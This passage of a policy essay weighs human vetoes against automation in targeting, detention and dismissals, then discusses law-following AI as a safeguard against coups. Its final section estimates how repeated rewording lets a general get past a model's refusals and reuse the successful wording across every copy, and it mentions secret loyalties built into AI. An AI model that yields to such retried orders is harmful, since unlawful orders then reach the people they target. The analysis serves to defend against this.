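The Cipher Brief article also makes the strongest case against human review in general. If one side lets machines observe, decide and act while the other waits for a person, the first side will act much sooner, however good the second side's software is. In its targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, the Pentagon now says that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. That possibility is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's public assurances that a human is always in the loop.

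But The Cipher Brief limits its argument to certain decisions, mainly in cyber operations, and says people should keep making most others. A government that takes 100 days to dismiss its officials, or half an hour to read a detention order, gives no foreign army an advantage. The objection therefore hardly applies to human review of the three functions above, except in a few emergencies such as an armed uprising.

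Weapons are a hard case because an army may buy fast autonomous systems for a foreign war and a leader may then turn them on the population. Human checks on those weapons help protect the country from its own leader, but slow checks on every use might lose the war. Forethought concedes that some safeguards would slow adoption, and that protecting democracy only matters if the democracy survives foreign competition. Requiring extra approvals only for domestic use is a reasonable compromise, but it depends on engineering that the leader's staff can't secretly undo, and nobody has yet shown that such limits would work in a crisis.

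War on the Rocks argues that armies should redesign human oversight instead of abandoning it. One of its proposals is to use AI as a "red team" to challenge each targeting recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds while the commander considers it. This could give a hurried reviewer better information, but it could also give them another confidently worded machine recommendation to accept. If both systems relied on the same outdated record, like the one used at Minab, neither would find the mistake.

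### Better machines and blocked orders

The Cipher Brief article poses a dilemma about having people review machines that are more accurate than they are. A reviewer who repeats the machine's work removes most of the reason for using the machine, but one who doesn't adds little. This is a good argument about catching errors, and it will get stronger as software improves.

It is much weaker against refusal. The officer in the imagined police ministry doesn't need to repeat the search of phone records to see that publishing an article isn't a crime.

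A War on the Rocks article describes a military decision where the facts and the law are settled. A commander responsible for many deaths is in a building that the army may lawfully bomb, but he is also in secret ceasefire talks that the strike would destroy. The article argues that no algorithm can resolve this, though it allows that AI may one day weigh such things better than people do. Even then, a person with sole control of a wise machine could ignore its advice. The case for involving many people is that they can refuse to cooperate, even if their judgment is no better than the machine's.

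People can also refuse to cooperate when they should, and each added veto makes this more likely. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 daily detention orders are lawful and 100 are not. Suppose also that each reviewer refuses 5 per cent of the lawful orders and 80 per cent of the unlawful ones, and that reviewers' mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Lawful orders blocked | Unlawful orders stopped |
|---|---|---|
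| One reviewer decides | 45 | 80 |
| All three must approve | 128 | 99 |
| Two of three must approve | 7 | 90 |

Requiring all three reviewers to approve stops almost every unlawful detention but also blocks 128 lawful ones, and some of those people may be dangerous. Requiring two of the three to approve stops more unlawful detentions and blocks fewer lawful ones than a single reviewer would, but it is easier for a minister with loyal staff to exploit than requiring all three. If a tenth of reviewers approve everything and the rest refuse every unlawful order, about 28 in 1,000 unlawful orders would get at least two approvals from three randomly chosen reviewers, while one in 1,000 would get all three.

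A government could require all three approvals but let the police appeal a refusal to a court. This would free fewer dangerous people by mistake and still keep the decision away from the minister. The appeals would require time and judges, which is another reason to reserve strict vetoes for a few functions.

### Leaders who choose their own reviewers

A reader commenting on Forethought's coup report suggested that leaders might use safeguards against coups as a reason to install allies as supervisors. Such supervisors would add no check, like the absorbed veto players Tsebelis describes. Random assignment helps only while most reviewers are independent. In the ministry with 400 reviewers, about 1 in 1,000 unlawful orders gets three approvals when 10 per cent of the reviewers are loyal to the minister. That rises to 216 in 1,000 when 60 per cent are loyal, and 729 in 1,000 when 90 per cent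 are.

The best reply is that reaching 60 per cent takes time. The minister would have to replace 200 people with loyalists, and each dismissal, hiring and refusal would give somebody a reason to go to a journalist or a court. Under the 20-second rule, the minister needs only one loyalist. Splitting the appointments between parliament, the courts and the civil service would slow the minister further.

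Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, but gives reasons to build them anyway. The leader would need other people's consent to remove some of them. Many leaders may be opportunists who would seize power only if they had an easy chance. And leaders who don't know who will next be able to seize power have a reason to support limits on everyone.

Those reasons are weakest against a patient leader who wins elections. In the AXRP interview, Davidson describes how heads of state fill courts and legislatures with loyalists and change the laws step by step. He names Venezuela as the clearest case. After enough years, parliament, the courts and the civil service might all appoint the same sort of reviewer. Human vetoes would have slowed the process and made it more visible, but voters and opposition parties would still have had to stop it.

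### AI systems that refuse unlawful orders

If AI does more of the state's work, perhaps the AI itself could refuse unlawful orders. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that developers design AI agents to obey the law. They contrast these agents with "AI henchmen", which they say might follow unlawful orders in government far more readily than human employees do. In a Lawfare article, they say that AI agents in high-stakes government work should refuse to break a core set of laws, including constitutional and criminal law.

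Forethought includes this idea in a broader set of rules. Under these rules, government AI should serve only legitimate state functions and no party's interests. Armies should buy AI from several independent developers, in case one of them has built in a secret loyalty. AI systems should alert outside bodies when someone asks for help with a coup, and companies and governments should keep records of how officials use AI. A company often can't check how officials use AI by itself, because government contracts may forbid it to keep any data.

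An AI system that refuses unlawful orders could help where human reviewers are weakest, because it can examine every order at machine speed, doesn't get tired, and has no career to lose. The law also gives it a clearer standard than morality would. LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* point out that law comes from a small set of recognised sources and that established procedures settle disputes about what it means.

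But courts can take months to settle those disputes, and a coup may be over in a night. Forethought says it is unclear what an AI system should do when different parties make contradictory claims about the law, such as when two people each claim to be president. Some steps towards a coup may also be legal. A reader of *Law-Following AI 3*, an earlier essay on the idea, objected that a law-following system in the 1940s would have handed Jews over to the Nazis. Requiring the system only to refuse unlawful orders, and not to enforce every law, answers part of this objection, but it doesn't help when a leader has changed the law before giving the order.

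Copies of a model also tend to fail together. Suppose a model refuses an unlawful order 99 per cent of the time, and a general can reword the order and try again. If each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 63 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). The general could then give the successful wording to every copy in the army. Alpha's commanders could learn from Vilnius, but a copy that keeps no memory of earlier attempts can't learn from them. Keeping records across attempts would help, but Forethought warns that reviewing them afterwards isn't enough for military systems, where a single wrong response could be catastrophic.

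Whoever trains the model can also change what it refuses. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) says the main innovation of the law-following AI proposal is to give AI agents legal duties without making them legal persons. A soldier takes such a duty seriously partly because a court can imprison him and partly because he will have to live with what he did. An AI agent's duty works only if the people who control its training want it to. Forethought notes that governments can't change a company's terms of service by themselves, but the Pentagon got the terms it wanted in February 2026 by signing with another company.

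Law-following AI is therefore a good complement to human vetoes but a poor replacement for them. In cyber defence, where people can't keep up, it may be the best safeguard available. People can keep up with decisions about armed force, detention and dismissals. If a government removed them from those decisions because its AI obeys the law, the decisive act would become retraining or replacing the model. A handful of engineers could probably do that, so it would need at least as many independent approvals as an arrest.
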